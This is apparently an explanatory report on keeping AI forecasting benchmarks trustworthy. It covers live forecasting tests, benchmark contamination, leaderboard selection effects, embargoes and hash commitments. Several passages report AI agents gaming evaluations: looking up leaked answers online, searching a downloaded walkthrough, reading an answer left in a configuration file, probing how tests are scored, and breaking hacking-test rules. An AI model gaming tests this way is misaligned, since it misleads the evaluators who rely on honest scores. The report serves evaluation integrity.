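Live tests avoid most of these problems because the answers don't exist yet. ForecastBench collects forecasts in rounds of 500 questions, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of its data and code. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and half from databases, such as records of stock prices. The organisers fix the questions ten days before forecasts are due and provide each market's price from that day. A developer can enter at most three sets of forecasts by email, according to *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026).

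Entrants can use tools, so they may be able to look up a newer price than the one they were given. On 3,175 resolved questions, Dominus found that the price on the due date had a Brier score of 0.0767, compared with 0.0843 for the price ten days earlier. The leaderboard measures market forecasts against the newer price, so an entrant who merely repeats the older one scores slightly worse.

ForecastBench converts the results to an index on which higher is better and always answering 50% would score about 50. In August 2026, repeating the older price would have scored 70.9 on market questions. ForecastBench's own test models typically scored 51.5 without that price and 68.1 with it, which is still lower than repeating it. Most of their apparent skill therefore came from the price.

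The latest results come from *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which the benchmark's operator, the Forecasting Research Institute, published in July 2026. Systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above superforecasters on market questions. By August it scored 76.6 on these questions, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters.

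This is good evidence that the best AI systems are close to superforecasters, but the human data are limited. The superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. Later comparisons depend on a statistical adjustment for differences between questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that improving AI systems are being compared with two-year-old human forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

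Matching superforecasters doesn't show that a system can beat the market. Dominus tested 527 sets of forecasts and found that 442 were significantly worse than the market. After a correction for the number of tests, none was significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each would have been significantly better if tested alone. Half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which left little room to improve on the price.

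### Metaculus's AI tournaments

Metaculus runs tournaments for AI bots and gives some of the same questions to professional forecasters, whose forecasts it hides from the bots. In the tournament that ran from 7 January to 15 April 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions about events due by May. Ten professionals answered 99 of those questions. Metaculus mainly used spot scores, so a bot couldn't gain from late updates.

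For the main comparison, Metaculus separately combined the forecasts of the ten professionals and the ten best bots. It chose the bots by their results on questions the professionals had not answered. This is a good precaution, because bots that got lucky on the shared questions would otherwise have been more likely to be chosen.

The bot team scored 1.25 points below the professionals, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 below to 2.37 above. The result is consistent with equal skill, but 99 questions are too few to rule out a modest lead for either side. Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot.

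The improvement was sudden. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists four earlier tournaments, from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, in which the bots trailed by 11.3, 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 points. Over the same period, several papers claimed, based on backtests, that AI had already matched the best humans. The live results give good reason to doubt those claims, although the papers tested different systems on different questions.

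A live test still doesn't protect against insiders. One of the spring questions asked whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. Some people at OpenAI probably knew the plans, and a bot run by one of them could have used that knowledge.

### What waiting costs

A new entry appears on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard after about ten days, once at least 225 database questions have resolved. The entry reaches the main leaderboard, which also includes market questions, after 50 days. A developer who waited for the main result before making each change could make only about seven changes a year. FutureX, another live benchmark, sets questions every week and returns results about two weeks after submission.

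By the time a live test produces results, the models it tested may no longer be the newest. The questions in ForecastGym opened on 14 September 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol after they had resolved. Tao and colleagues could still run the model on the saved search results, which a purely live test would not have allowed, but they left it out of the ranking because it might have known the outcomes.

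Questions with near deadlines also give quick results. ForecastGym used only questions due to close within 14 days, and a model that does well on these may not do well on questions about the next year or two. A live test of two-year forecasts takes two years, and by then most developers will have stopped using the model.

Scores from different periods are also hard to compare because the questions change. On ForecastBench, the superforecasters' index for market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. Dominus attributes the fall to harder questions in the pool, which changed the scale. Anyone comparing two systems should use scores from the same day or, preferably, compare forecasts on the same questions.

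*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tries to avoid the wait for real events by asking about events in simulated game worlds. The researchers store each game's state privately and can run it forward to get the answers, so they can produce new questions whenever they need them, and no news article can reveal the outcomes. But a model that predicts the games well may not predict elections or product launches well, and researchers need live questions about real events to test whether it does.

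## Keeping benchmark answers away from models and their developers

The answer to a benchmark item exists from the day someone writes the item, and organisers often reuse items for years. In that time the answer can reach a model through its training data, a web search during the test or a file left on the test computer. The developer may also hold a copy of the test set, or submit many versions of a model and publish only the best score.

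### Answers in the training data

Some benchmarks are built from problems whose answers are already public. SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, takes its items from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each item pairs a reported problem with the fix that a human programmer wrote. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 items and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of new models.

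In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which is that many of the hidden tests reject correct work. OpenAI audited 138 items that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. It found serious faults in 59.4% of them, such as tests that required a function name the problem description never mentioned. That is about 82 items, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of these and solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best score was already 80.9%.

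The other reason is contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not mention. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that the project had added this parameter around version 4.1. Faulty items can help an organiser detect contamination, because a model that hasn't seen the answer should rarely pass them.

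OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every item. GPT-5 had the answers and 15 turns per item to draw out what the other model had memorized. In the cases that looked worst, another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced exact details of some items. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix, including the line numbers.

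This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the items or their fixes in training, but weaker evidence that this raised their scores. OpenAI gives examples but not the share of items that each model could recall, and a model that can recall a fix might have been able to write it without having seen it.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which it had found rarer and milder contamination, but later withdrew that advice too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' scores on the 731 public items rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the items are broken. Some of the faults make items easier, because the tests are lax enough to pass an incomplete fix, so a score of 80% is not proof of a leak even with that many broken items. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) presents a cleaned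 version meant to be harder to game.

### Answers found during the test

A model that didn't see a benchmark's answers in training can still find them if it can search the web. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) tested three search agents from the company Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. On about 3.4% of the questions, each agent retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing datasets and models. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%.

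Leaks on this scale change the overall score by half a point at most, which matters only when models' scores are very close. But answers can also appear on sites other than Hugging Face. When the researchers limited searches to pages from before the benchmark's release, scores on the whole exam also fell, most clearly for Perplexity's Deep Research agent. Some of the later pages were probably copies or discussions of the questions, though others may have been legitimate new sources.

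In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied six sets of medical questions, which exam-preparation sites and forums often copy. They report that contamination raised scores by up to 4%, with the largest increase on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That figure matches the gap between the main agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 whose search results contained no suspicious links (20.8%). With so few questions, a gap of this size could easily be chance, and the agent found an explicit answer for only three of the 149.

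The results for MedMCQA, an older and larger set, are more convincing. The agent found the answer online for nearly a quarter of these questions. It got 97.5% right when it found the answer but no other copies of the question, and 84.4% right when its searches returned suspicious links but the pages it read contained neither the question nor the answer. Some of the difference may be because widely copied questions are easier.

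In 2025, Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), searched the records of past coding and hacking tests and found much lower rates. Models had succeeded by looking up the solution in 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and in 0.1% of runs on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. Both figures are lower bounds, since the search could have missed cases. On Cybench, only o3 and GPT-5, which were among the most capable models tested, succeeded this way. In one run, GPT-5 downloaded an online walkthrough of the puzzle and searched it for text in the format of the answer.

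Blocking the web does not help if the answer is already on the test computer. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench answer accidentally left in a configuration file. On SWE-bench Verified, the model's copy of a project could include later history containing the human fix. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the developer Poolside found that all four benchmarks it used to test its models' tool use exposed solutions through either the project history or web search. Poolside removed the history before running its tests, then reviewed the runs and found no significant cheating.

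A model that finds a leaked answer online might have solved the question without it. Rerunning the question with the leak blocked is therefore fairer than marking the answer wrong, though it takes longer. Anthropic flagged 11 such cases when it tested a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. It blocked the leaking pages and reran the 11 questions, and the agents still got eight right. The team's score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, whereas marking all 11 answers wrong would have lowered it by almost 0.9 points. In a separate test of a single agent, Anthropic marked three flagged answers wrong without rerunning the questions, which also lowered the score by 0.24 points.

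Agents may also try to learn how a test is scored. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation in which METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found this behaviour in OpenAI's agents.

### Developers with access to the test set

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. Epoch keeps almost all of them private, so their answers are unlikely to turn up in a web search. But OpenAI has most of the answers, because it paid for the benchmark.

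Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems. OpenAI could see all the problems and solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch would withhold. Epoch needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received permission only later, before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Even then, Epoch did not at first disclose OpenAI's ownership and access. Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems had not known these details. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part.

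OpenAI's access to the problems is not evidence that it trained on them. But a developer can benefit from a test set without training on it, for example by testing several versions of a model on the problems and releasing the one that scores highest.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes how much of the benchmark OpenAI had in early 2026. In Tiers 1–3, the main part of the benchmark, OpenAI had all 290 problems and the solutions to 237. In Tier 4, a harder set of 48, it had 28 problems with their solutions, and Epoch withheld both the problems and the solutions for the other 20. The Tier 4 arrangement is safer because a developer that has problems without solutions can pay mathematicians to solve them or have its own models try many times.

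Secrecy also means that fewer people can check the problems for mistakes. In June 2026 Epoch released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The page also discloses OpenAI's funding and exclusive access. Errors like these can help an organiser detect leaks, since a model that gives the same wrong answer as a faulty answer key may well have seen the key.

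A private problem can also have a shortcut in published work. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently using a 2011 paper that the problem's author did not know about. Epoch lets models look up mathematics papers, so this was not a leak under its rules, but the problem was easier than its author intended.

### Publishing the best of many entries

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks models by visitors' votes, as the invented leaderboard L does. There is no answer key to steal, but a developer can enter many unreleased versions of a model under false names and publish only the one that scores best.

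In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted these private entries between January and March 2025. Meta had 27 before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google had 10. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, so they have an interest in the result.

The researchers also entered two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

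Arena replied that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer that publishes only its highest score benefits from the noise. One copy's margin was about 21 points either way, which suggests a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in a score) of about 11 points. If a developer tested 27 identical copies with that standard error and published only the highest score, that score would be about 20 points too high on average.

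Singh and colleagues' simulations produced gains of 50 points or more. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical reply, objects that the size of the gain depends entirely on how widely the simulated scores were assumed to vary. Arena estimates a smaller gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and says this advantage disappears as new votes arrive after the release.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. Arena simulated identical models, whose scores differ only by luck. In practice, a developer's versions also differ in quality, and the gain from choosing a better one does not fade. Arena considers this a benefit because the developer has used the leaderboard to find its best model. But the version that Arena's voters like best may not be the best at other work. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was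 customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added Meta's publicly released version to the leaderboard.

Private entries also give developers more of the voters' questions to train on. Singh and colleagues trained one model on data with no Arena conversations and another on data that was 70% Arena conversations. The first won 23.5% of its comparisons on a related test, ArenaHard, and the second won 49.9%. Arena points out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed items and an AI judge, so the result may not apply to the live leaderboard. It is still good evidence that training on similar questions can raise a score on this kind of test.

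Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as updated in April 2026, still allows private testing of several versions. If Arena tested a model privately before release, it labels the score preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Developers that give the public early access through Arena must confirm in writing that the version they tested is the one they will release. These rules address lucky scores and swapped models, but they do not reveal how many versions a developer tried.

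### Protections and how they fail

The most direct protection is a held-out test set, which the organiser keeps from the public and from developers. But if a model runs on its developer's computers, as most leading commercial models do, every test sends the developer the questions. The developer could save them and work out the answers before the next test. The organiser can ask the developer not to keep the questions, but usually can't check. It is safer to run the model on the organiser's computers, if the developer allows it, or to use each question only a few times.

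For items that must be public, organisers can add the same unique string of random characters, called a marker string, to every file. Developers can search their training data for the string and delete any file that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on at least one of the files. But the string keeps files out of training data only if developers filter for it, and a copy of the question on a forum won't include it. The human fixes for SWE-bench tasks are in the original projects, which don't contain the string.

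OpenAI also recommends putting a password on published test files. This keeps out programs that collect web pages for training, but anyone who has the password can post an open copy. Han and colleagues found that the agents had retrieved answers to Humanity's Last Exam from copies that other users had uploaded to Hugging Face without access controls.

Organisers can instead replace the items regularly, as live forecasting tests do. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes software that continually collects new coding tasks from GitHub. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) does something similar for web research, with questions based on facts from the previous 90 days. Models that used search scored about 25 to 40 points lower on it than on BrowseComp, according to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*. Human testers took about as long on both and solved similar numbers of questions,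 so the new questions don't seem to be harder.

A model may have learned older facts from ordinary web pages unrelated to the test, so that drop does not directly measure leaked answers. New items also go out of date, because a model released six months later may have trained on the same facts. The organiser then needs a new batch to test it, and scores from different batches are hard to compare, as on ForecastBench. Organisers can publish each batch after they replace it, so that outsiders can look for faults without helping the models in the next test.

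Offline tests prevent models from looking up answers. In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI says it will run coding tests without internet access. In hacking tests, it will let models install software and visit a list of approved sites, since people doing this work also consult documentation. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a similar setup, which also deletes the project history after the date of each problem report. Neither measure removes what the model learned in training. A model that depends on looking things up may also score lower offline than it would in real use.

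Telling models not to cheat helps, but it doesn't replace keeping the answers away from them. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that every model it checked for cheating tried to break the rules of its hacking tests, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

Organisers need to log who opens the answers and when, and to record everything the model does during the test. The access log narrows the search if the answers leak, but it doesn't cover what someone remembered or photographed, or what a developer did with a file after downloading it. The SWE-bench team publishes records of what models did for entries on its leaderboard, so when users discovered that models could read the project history, they could check which results it had affected. CAISI uses several AI models to review its records and gives them the intended solutions,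 which makes shortcuts easier to spot. Reviewers still miss cases, and Anthropic found the BrowseComp leaks described above only after improving its detection software.

Singh and colleagues recommend limiting each developer to about three private entries at a time and publishing every score, including those of versions it never releases. The limit alone reduces how much a developer can gain from luck, but a developer could get around it by entering models one after another. Publishing the scores lets readers see how many attempts a high score took. Neither rule works for a test with public items and answers, because the developer can run it privately as often as it likes.

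Independent scoring prevents a developer from choosing favourable settings or reporting only its best run. For example, the SWE-bench team ran the current models itself in February 2026 (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). Independent scoring does not fix scores contaminated by leaked test items, and the scorer may depend on a developer's money, as Epoch did for FrontierMath.

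Independent scores can also differ from the developer's for innocent reasons. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI's results may have differed from Epoch's because OpenAI used better supporting software, more computing power or a different set of problems (180 instead of 290). A forecasting question about a benchmark score should therefore specify whose result counts and which version of the benchmark it covers.

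### Comparing public and held-out scores

If an organiser has both public and held-out items, the gap between a model's scores on them can reveal a leak. Suppose a model gets 80% of 500 public items right and 68% of 300 held-out items that are equally hard. The standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{500} + \frac{0.68 \times 0.32}{300}} = 0.032$$

or 3.2 points. The 12-point gap is about 3.7 standard errors, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

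The organiser can also estimate how many items leaked. Let f be the share of public items that leaked, and suppose the model always gets leaked items right and gets 68% of the others right. Then

$$0.80 = f + 0.68(1-f)$$

$$f = \frac{0.80-0.68}{1-0.68} = 0.375$$

About 188 of the public items (37.5%) would have leaked. The model would have solved about 128 of these anyway, so the leak would have added about 60 correct answers. Allowing for chance variation in both scores, the 95% range for the leaked share is roughly 22% to 53%.

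The estimate of 60 extra answers is more reliable than the estimate of 188 leaked items, because the second depends on more assumptions about the leak. If the model gets only 90% of leaked items right, for example because it remembers some of them badly, the same gain of 60 answers implies a leaked share of about 55%. If the leak covered only items that the model would otherwise have failed, 60 leaked items would be enough to produce that gain.

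This assumes that the two sets are equally hard. The best way to ensure this is to write all 800 items first and then choose at random which ones to publish. If the organiser wrote the held-out items later, perhaps to make the test harder, a gap could appear even without a leak.

An organiser who did not split the items at random can check whether the public and held-out sets are equally hard by giving samples from both to people who have seen neither, as LiveBrowseComp did. Another check is to run an older model, released before the public items or their answers appeared anywhere. If it scores 47% on the public items and 46% on the held-out ones, the sets are probably about equally hard for models. If it scores 52% and 46%, difficulty may explain about half of the newer model's 12-point gap, and the remaining six points are no longer clear evidence of a leak. This second check is hard to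 use on SWE-bench because many of the fixes were on GitHub before today's kind of model existed.

In Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the held-out ones. The 10-point gap could be due to chance, since it is only about 1.3 standard errors with just 53 held-out problems. The same calculation as before gives a leaked share of 17%, with a range from zero to nearly 40%.

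The gap was reversed in Tier 4, where GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI had and 55% of those it had never received. Epoch reports that neither gap is statistically significant. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, five of them from the held-out set. These results give no sign that OpenAI's access raised its models' scores, but the sets are too small to rule out a modest effect.

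The comparison can also miss a leak if the held-out answers have leaked too, because both scores rise and the gap shrinks. Small leaks are hard to detect as well. If 10% of the 500 public items had leaked, the model's expected score on them would rise from 68% to 71.2%, which could easily move it up a leaderboard. But the public score alone has a standard error of about two points, so the organiser would usually miss a leak of that size even with thousands of held-out items.

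## Holding results under embargo until forecasts are locked

Even if a benchmark's answers never leak, the evaluator sees a model's score before the public does and usually tells the developer. Journalists may get it a day or two before publication. Under an embargo, these people agree to keep the score secret until a set time. They still know it, so an organiser who relies on the embargo alone has to trust all of them. It is safer to lock the forecasts before the result exists. The embargo then mainly protects people who are still forecasting or trading elsewhere.

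### What the agreement has to cover

The US Department of Commerce defines an embargo as early access to data for people who explicitly agree not to share it, or use it in an unauthorised way, before a specific date and time. Forecasting embargoes need the ban on use, because someone who has promised only not to publish a score could still enter a forecast based on it.

*Security and Release Procedures* (Arora, 2025) describes the rules at the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates US economic growth. BEA employees see only the figures they need for their work. Once the figures are final, BEA gives the most important ones to the President through the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers. The director may show them to certain Commerce Department officials up to 30 minutes before publication and, in rare cases, to other officials or journalists. In those rare cases, the recipients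 must first agree not to share or use the data, and BEA must log each person's name, what they received and when. BEA employees may not trade once they know part of a major figure, and they must check that a figure is public before answering questions about it.

An organiser can copy most of this for a benchmark score, but should also write into the agreement what ends the embargo early. It should end if someone publishes the score, the developer releases the model ahead of schedule, or the evaluator finds a danger people need to know about. One named person, reachable at night, should decide whether to end it. The organiser should then publish the score to everyone at once, since otherwise only those who saw a leak can use it.

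### Sealed rooms

The strictest form of embargo is a lock-up, in which people study the data in a sealed room and can't contact anyone outside until publication. The US Department of Labor began holding lock-ups for journalists in the mid-1980s and built a facility for them in 1988. Reporters typically had 30 minutes to read the figures and write their stories. At the release time, officials opened the communication lines and reporters sent their stories.

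The lock-up was meant to help reporters be accurate, but some news organisations also sold high-speed data feeds to traders. Their reporters could load the figures in advance, so these clients got them before people who had to download them from the department's website. The department closed the room in March 2020 because of the pandemic and made the closure permanent that June. In its notice *Announcing Discontinuation of the DOL Lock-Up Facility for Participating News Media Organizations*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2020) reported that journalists had written accurate stories within minutes without early access. Stories on the March figures appeared only slightly later than those of the month before, and at least one appeared earlier. This compares only two months, but it suggests that reporters gained little from the lock-up when the figures were simple and familiar. They might need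 more time with a long technical report on a new AI model.

The US Department of Agriculture had already stopped giving journalists early access to its crop reports in August 2018. Traders had been exploiting a two-second lag in the transmission of its crop data, according to the Star Tribune's *USDA to stop giving media early access to crop reports* (2018). The department kept the lock-up for its own staff. The National Agricultural Statistics Service's *Questions and Answers about Statistical Reporting Procedures* describes a guarded entrance, sealed window shades, and disconnected phone and internet lines. Staff leave their phones outside, and nobody who enters may leave until the report is out. The Secretary of Agriculture doesn't learn the contents until he or she enters the room to sign the report.

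Britain made a similar change. In March 2020 the head of its Office for National Statistics (ONS) suspended the sealed briefings for news agencies and moved market-sensitive releases to 7:00 am, before UK markets open (Diamond, 2020). The ONS later said it did not intend to resume the briefings, because two years without them had shown that it could release data in an orderly way.

The main statistical agencies in both countries have therefore given up the press lock-up. Their present rules still allow some early access.

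| Publisher | Standard release time | Who can see figures early |
|---|---|---|
| US Bureau of Labor Statistics | 8:30 am Eastern for major indicators | A limited number of outsiders, including White House economic officials |
| BEA | Announced before the year begins | The President, certain officials and, rarely, journalists |
| ONS | 9:30 am, or 7:00 am if market-sensitive | Nobody outside except in exceptional cases, which it publishes |
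| UK Department for Culture, Media and Sport | 9:30 am | Ministers, officials and press officers, up to 24 hours ahead |

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) ended ministers' routine early access to its statistics in July 2017, after reports of suspicious market movements before its releases, according to Research Professional News (2017). Other British departments still allow early access. The Department for Culture, Media and Sport's *Release Practice Policy* (2026) requires the department to list, on each release's page, everyone who had it. Forecasting organisers could publish a similar list after resolving a question, so that others could check whether anyone on it had submitted a forecast.

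### How embargoes break

White House economic officials receive the monthly jobs figures the afternoon before publication and sign agreements to keep them confidential, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Trump brushes off early posting of confidential jobs figures*. They also write a summary for the President. At 8:20 pm on 8 January 2026, President Trump posted a graph containing figures due at 8:30 the next morning, as CBS News' *Trump posted some U.S. jobs data before its official release on Friday* reported.

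According to a former Bureau of Labor Statistics employee in The American Prospect's *Dispatches From Trump's War on Information* (2026), the President assumed he could publish the rest of the material because only the first page had an embargo label. Officials agreed to label every page in future. The account comes from one anonymous source, but labelling every page is still worthwhile because it takes almost no effort and people often pass on a single chart without the cover page.

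Results can also leak through a website. In November 2025 the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces Britain's official budget forecasts, accidentally made one available early. The BBC (2025) explained that people could guess its web address because it followed the pattern of earlier ones. Someone who had already tried 32 times that morning opened the document at 11:35, and Reuters began publishing details six minutes later. The first review found 43 early downloads, but a later one found at least 24,701, according to City AM's *Budget documents accessed thousands of times before release*. An organiser should upload a result only at the release time, or at least give it a random address, and shouldn't trust a first count of who saw it.

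### Evaluators who test a model before release

AI developers often let outside evaluators test a model before launch, usually through a private connection to the developer's computers. In 2024, for example, the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The evaluators send their findings to the developer and may publish a report at launch.

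These arrangements mostly protect the developer's secrets. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. Such an agreement may not clearly forbid an evaluator's employee from quietly entering a forecast, so it should include an explicit ban.

The embargo should also cover bets on the launch date, since receiving the model suggests that a release is near. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer's staff may also be able to read its answers and work out the score before the evaluator has finished, so the access log has to include both organisations. The organiser can keep the log private until the launch, because even publishing the evaluator's name could give away the date.

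### The 2025 Olympiad announcements

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high-school students. Two days later Google announced that its model had also scored 35 out of 42 points. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), OpenAI had not entered the competition, and three former medallists graded its answers. IMO graders marked Google's answers. The companies then publicly disagreed about whether OpenAI had announced too soon.

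Willison (2025) quotes both sides. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said his company had respected the IMO Board's original request that all AI labs wait until independent experts had verified the official results and the students had "received the acclamation they deserved". Noam Brown of OpenAI said a board member had asked OpenAI to wait until after the award ceremony, and that it had done so. OpenAI announced its result at about 6 pm in eastern Australia, where the contest took place, and Brown said nobody had asked it to wait longer. About two months earlier, the IMO had invited OpenAI to take part in a version using Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Brown said OpenAI had declined because it was working on ordinary written proofs, and that nobody had offered it a version using those.

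Harmonic, another AI company, said the board had asked it and other participating companies to wait until 28 July, according to a reposted news article, *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*. TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI* also reported that waiting was apparently a condition for formal participants.

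Regardless of what had been agreed, a grader at the contest objects in *IMO 2025* (2025) that OpenAI made its announcement within an hour of the students receiving their medals. At a dinner straight after the ceremony, employees of another AI company brought laptops over to graders and asked them to mark their model's solutions on the spot.

These accounts can all be true. One board member may have asked OpenAI to wait for the ceremony, while the board asked official participants to wait another week. If so, OpenAI broke no promise, though it could have asked what the other companies had agreed to. An embargo binds only those who agree to it, and OpenAI didn't need the IMO's help to run its model on the problems or hire its own graders.

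A forecasting question that relied on the 28 July date would have stayed open for nine days after the first announcement. Anyone writing such a question should assume that results will come out as soon as the least patient company decides to announce. The IMO could have reduced the confusion by publishing one request, with an exact time, to all companies, including those that had not entered.

### Committing with a hash

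A forecaster or evaluator can prove that a text hasn't changed without showing it to anyone in advance. They use a hash function, a public formula that turns any text into a short fingerprint called a hash. One common function, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has publicly shown a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash, so the author can't swap in a different text later.

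Suppose Alice expects model M to score 73.4% on benchmark B. She writes a file with her name, the question and her forecast, and publishes the file's hash. After the result is out, she publishes the file. Anyone can then compute its hash and check that it matches the one she published earlier. She has to keep an exact copy of the file, because even an extra space would change the hash.

Alice also needs to add a long random string to the file. Without it, a laptop could hash a file for each of the 1,001 possible scores from 0.0% to 100.0% in a fraction of a second and see which hash matched hers. A 128-bit random string gives about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities for each score, far too many to try. She reveals the string with the rest of the file.

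A hash doesn't show how many other forecasts Alice made. She could publish 1,001 hashes, one for each possible score, and later reveal only the forecast that turned out to be correct. The organiser can prevent this by accepting one hash per person and listing them all before the result is known. Alice could still get around the limit by using pseudonyms unless the organiser checked identities.

Forecasters must also have a reason to reveal their mistakes. Suppose Alice thinks a yes-or-no event has a 50% chance but commits to a forecast of 99%. If the event happens, she reveals the forecast and gets a Brier score of 0.0001. If it doesn't, she claims to have lost the file, and an organiser who treats missing forecasts as 50% gives her 0.25. Her expected score is about 0.125, half the 0.25 she would get from an honest forecast of 50%. Giving every missing forecast a score of 1, the worst possible,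 removes this advantage.

A hash also doesn't show what Alice knew. An engineer who has already seen M's score can still commit to it as a forecast. The hash proves only that the file existed by the time the hash appeared, and only if that time is recorded somewhere Alice can't alter it, such as on the organiser's page. Including her name in the file stops someone else from copying her hash and later presenting her forecast as their own.

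Evaluators can use the same method for results. An evaluator who has M's score while forecasts are still open can publish a hash of the score, which lets everyone check later that the evaluator didn't change it after seeing the forecasts. But the evaluator could have run the test ten times and committed to the highest score, so the organiser should fix the number of runs in advance.

### A timetable for a benchmark question

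Suppose developer D has announced model M but won't release it until 10 June. An organiser wants forecasts of M's score on a held-out part of benchmark B. An outside evaluator will run the test.

| Time (UTC) | What happens |
|---|---|
| 4 May | D, the evaluator and the organiser agree on the version of M, the settings, the number of runs and the list of people who may see the result |
| 11 May, 12:00 | Forecasting opens, with all these rules public except the names |
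| 22 May, 12:00 | Forecasts lock, and the organiser publishes a hash of the file containing all of them |
| 22 May, 18:00 | The evaluator gets access to M and starts the test, and software logs everyone who opens the results |
| 27 May | The evaluator finishes, checks the score and publishes its hash, then sends the score to D |
| 29 May, 14:00 | The evaluator publishes the score and the organiser publishes the forecasts |

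The six hours between the lock and the start of the test are the most important interval, because they ensure that the official score doesn't exist before the lock and so can't be leaked by then. D's staff still know more than outsiders, since they have probably run M on the public part of B. The organiser should therefore keep them out of the competition.

Results can also leak before the lock. Suppose someone posts D's internal score on the public items at 15:20 on 19 May, and the organiser notices at 15:45 and stops accepting forecasts. If the rules require an early close to use the last hourly snapshot, the forecasts standing at 15:00 count. Backdating the close by only 45 minutes gives forecasters almost no reason to misreport.

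A leak after forecasts are locked can't change the ranking. The evaluator should still publish the score as soon as it has checked it, because people who saw the leak could be trading on it in other markets. Holding the score until the launch on 10 June, as D may prefer, would add 12 days of secrecy without making the competition fairer.

Because of the early lock, the public forecast will be a week old when the score appears. The organiser could run a second, unscored forecast during that week for readers who want the latest estimate, and warn them that some participants may have seen the result.

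### Safety findings that can't wait

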